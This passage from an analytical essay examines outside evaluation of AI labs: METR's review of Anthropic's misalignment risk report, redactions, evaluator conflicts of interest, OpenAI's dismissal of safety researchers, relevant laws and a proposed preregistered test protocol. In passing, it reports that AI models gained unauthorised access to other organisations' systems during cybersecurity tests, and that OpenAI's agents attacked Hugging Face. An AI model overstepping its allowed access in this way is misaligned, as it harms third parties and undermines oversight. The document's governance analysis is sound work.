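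Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. This is much less reassuring than unqualified agreement would be, because the models keep becoming more capable.

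The public version of the report also omitted examples, withheld by Anthropic, that led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A member of the public who read everything available could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Even so, a veto could create the same problem as the unpublished antidepressant trials, since readers would see only the reviews a lab had allowed.

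Anthropic had announced better terms five days before the review came out. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic gave up its right to block what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

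A company with a right to redact can still remove much of an outside evaluation's evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This right was broader than the narrow categories in Anthropic's announcement, possibly because the assessment had its own terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

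The reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether it applies to each deletion. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to share its main conclusions about risk. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

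Outside evaluation can also help before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. METR's role was indirect, but Anthropic might not have looked at those files again if it had not been preparing to share transcripts with an outsider.

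### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic's test of independence requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. METR takes no cash from AI labs for its work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that refusing cash is not enough, because METR accepts free use of the labs' models for its research, and this access could be worth millions of dollars. METR also shares a building with some lab employees and has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that part of METR's money came through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

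This criticism is hostile in tone, and some of it is speculative. METR's willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate also suggests that it doesn't simply do what its friends would like. But the comparison with financial auditors is fair. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would normally have to withdraw, whereas METR discloses such ties in general terms. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the findings, which seems an inexpensive way to address the criticism.

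METR also has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. An evaluator in that position may hesitate over a harsh finding if it fears losing the access it needs for its next evaluation, even without a threat.

Hiring several evaluators makes it harder for a lab to rely on one friendly opinion. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so even if it owns no shares in Anthropic, it has more reason than METR to want those models to sell well.

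The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI does not audit labs itself but proposes four levels of assurance, from a short review based on limited information up to continuous checks strong enough for rival governments to trust. METR's review of the misalignment argument would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, and its embedded team somewhat higher.

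Auditing the company matters for conflicts of interest because a test of a model can't show who got access to it or why. An auditor who could read a lab's approval records might notice that an executive's venture got a model two months before its competitors did. But the auditor would need to know which companies the executives had invested in, and might not think to ask.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

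Even an evaluator with good formal access depends on employees to volunteer information it didn't know to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI over contact with METR may have made employees there less likely to do so. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

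The researchers dispute that account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

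OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which policies they broke, so outsiders can't judge who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still break a reasonable rule, for instance by sending customer data through an insecure channel. A company could also use a broad confidentiality rule to punish someone for an unwelcome disclosure. METR had already published its report on the attack in late August, so the dismissals did not keep that investigation from the public. Neither side has linked the dismissals to Altman's investments.

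The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees don't know what the three did wrong. A lab could reduce this uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and which channels they may use. It could also let the evaluator give its account before the lab disciplines anyone for talking to it.

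### What the law requires

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Executives' stakes in other companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they use outside assessors and how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties to publish, with no requirement to commission an audit | Not covered |
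| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the riskiest models, with exceptions | Not covered |

SB 53 would let a large developer comply by reporting that no outside evaluator was involved. It also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could harm security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The unredacted version is useful to a regulator who later suspects that a developer hid something embarrassing.

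The law protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who reported the same danger to METR might have less protection than one who reported it to the government.

The EU code goes furthest on evaluation. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have both the expertise and permission to handle dangerous information.

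None of these rules would require a lab to disclose that its chief executive part-owned a company applying for special access. The gap is understandable because the rules mostly address catastrophic risks to the public, but an evaluator could satisfy all three without asking about Altman's investments. The state rules may also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could abandon that pledge more easily than a legal requirement.

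### A protocol for the protein claim

OpenAI's claim about the proteins that GPT-4b micro redesigned would be a good candidate for a registered outside test. The procedure below is one way to run that test.

1. **Register the outcome and baseline.** OpenAI and Retro post a dated plan with one primary outcome, such as the number of colonies per 100,000 skin cells that pass a standard set of stem-cell tests by day 28. The baseline is the natural Yamanaka factors, delivered in the same way.
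2. **Include rival designs.** The test covers Retro's best combination, the best variants its scientists designed by hand, and the "super-SOX" proteins that other researchers have built. Each set's designers choose its dose.
3. **Code the samples.** A contract manufacturer makes all the mRNA and numbers the tubes. A university statistician keeps the key. The natural factors appear twice, under different numbers.
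4. **Use two unaffiliated laboratories.** Neither has financial ties to OpenAI, Retro or the inventors of the rival proteins. Each tests cells from six donors.
5. **Fix the analysis.** The claim passes if the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over the natural factors lies entirely above twofold.
6. **Publish whatever results.** A journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the experiment starts, and neither company can withdraw it.

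OpenAI's 50-fold figure depended on a baseline close to zero, a problem that starting with many cells avoids. If the natural factors convert 0.05% of cells, 100,000 cells will produce about 50 colonies, enough for a fairly stable ratio. Waiting until day 28 gives the slower factors time to work. The two tubes of natural factors should give similar counts, and the gap between them will show how much of the difference between other tubes could be noise.

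Twelve donors may sound too few. Suppose the improvement typically varies between donors by a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The 95% interval would then extend

2.2 × 1 / √12 = 0.64

on each side of the average, and 2^0.64 is about 1.56. A measured fivefold improvement would have an interval from 3.2 to 7.8 and would pass easily. An improvement of 2.5 times would not pass, because its interval would start at 1.6. If the real effect is anywhere near 50-fold, a small experiment will find it.

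This would test the proteins but not the model's hit rate, which is the more important claim for OpenAI's customers. To test the hit rate, OpenAI would have to deposit a list of the model's designs and a list from a rival method before anyone tested them, and the laboratories would then test every design on both lists. If the true hit rates were 50% and 25%, about 58 designs from each method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

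OpenAI and Retro should pay for the outside evaluation, since they benefit from the claim, but they should pay the full amount in advance to an intermediary such as a university. The intermediary would choose the laboratories and pay them the same fee whatever the result. A laboratory hoping for more work from OpenAI might still want to please it, so the intermediary should avoid using the same laboratories every time.

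### Adapting it to a safety judgment

Suppose a biology company partly owned by a lab's chief executive applies for a model with fewer restrictions on questions about viruses. The lab can decide by much the same procedure. Before testing, its staff write down the questions, the grading rules, the score at which they will refuse access, and the security controls the company must have. The baseline is what the company's scientists could already do with the public model and ordinary reference works. Graders score the answers without knowing which version produced them.

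Publishing the questions themselves could be dangerous. The lab could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that anyone with the file can compute and that would change if someone altered even one word. An auditor with access to the file could later confirm that it was the original. A dated record of the threshold is particularly useful because labs revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August report listed changes to two of its own, for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can be sensible, but readers need to know whether they came before or after a model's results.

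Two outside biosecurity experts would then review the application with the company's name removed, alongside applications from companies in which no executive has a stake. An expert may still recognise a small company from its research. But over several years, an auditor could compare the experts' and the lab's approval rates for executives' ventures and for other companies.

A small sample is a bigger problem here than in the protein test. If 100 dangerous questions produce no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a company that asked 10,000 similar questions would get about 300 harmful answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000 questions without a failure. A small test is therefore likely to favour the venture because it misses rare problems. The plan should say that the lab will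 refuse access if the test is too small or the experts disagree.

A fixed list of questions also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The experts should be free to explore the model in other ways, but they should report what they find separately from the planned results. That way, an unexpected finding can still stop the release, but the lab can't use an unplanned success to excuse a failure on the main test.

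### Cost, delay and secrecy

Suppose each laboratory in the protein test needed two people for four months, at $15,000 a month each, and $60,000 of materials. The total would be

2 × (2 × 4 × $15,000 + $60,000) = $360,000.

These figures are illustrative, and testing over 100 designs for the hit rate would cost more. But $360,000 is less than 0.04% of the $1 billion that Retro was trying to raise in January 2025, and about 1.4% of what Altman would gain if the value of his stake rose 10%. Spending that much looks reasonable when an executive has a large stake and the venture is seeking investors, though it would be excessive for a routine announcement.

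Delay is often a weaker objection to these checks than it seems. OpenAI published its detailed results seven months after the first press report on the proteins, long enough for a four-month test. A lab that can't wait could announce the result as preliminary and link to the registered plan. Delaying a safety judgment could hold up useful medical research, so the lab might give the company the public model in the meantime. It should make other applicants wait for the same checks, or the executive's venture will be at a disadvantage because of an interest its staff can't control.

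Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold the amino-acid sequences from competitors, but not to avoid the test, because the laboratories need only numbered tubes and a contract that forbids them to identify the contents. Retro could file for patents first and release the sequences later, since patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months anyway. Keeping the sequences secret permanently is harder to justify if the companies also want scientists to rely on the result.

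Biosecurity can justify permanent secrecy. If a model designed a protein that made a virus more infectious, the laboratories should not publish the sequence, and perhaps should not make the protein at all. They could still publish the number of designs, the success rate and the decision that followed. Somebody other than the lab or the venture should decide what to remove, because either could use a security argument to hide a disappointing result. The published version should include a statement like METR's on how far the conclusions depend on the missing evidence. Retro's stem-cell proteins don't appear to raise this problem, so commercial interests are probably the only strong reason to keep their sequences secret.
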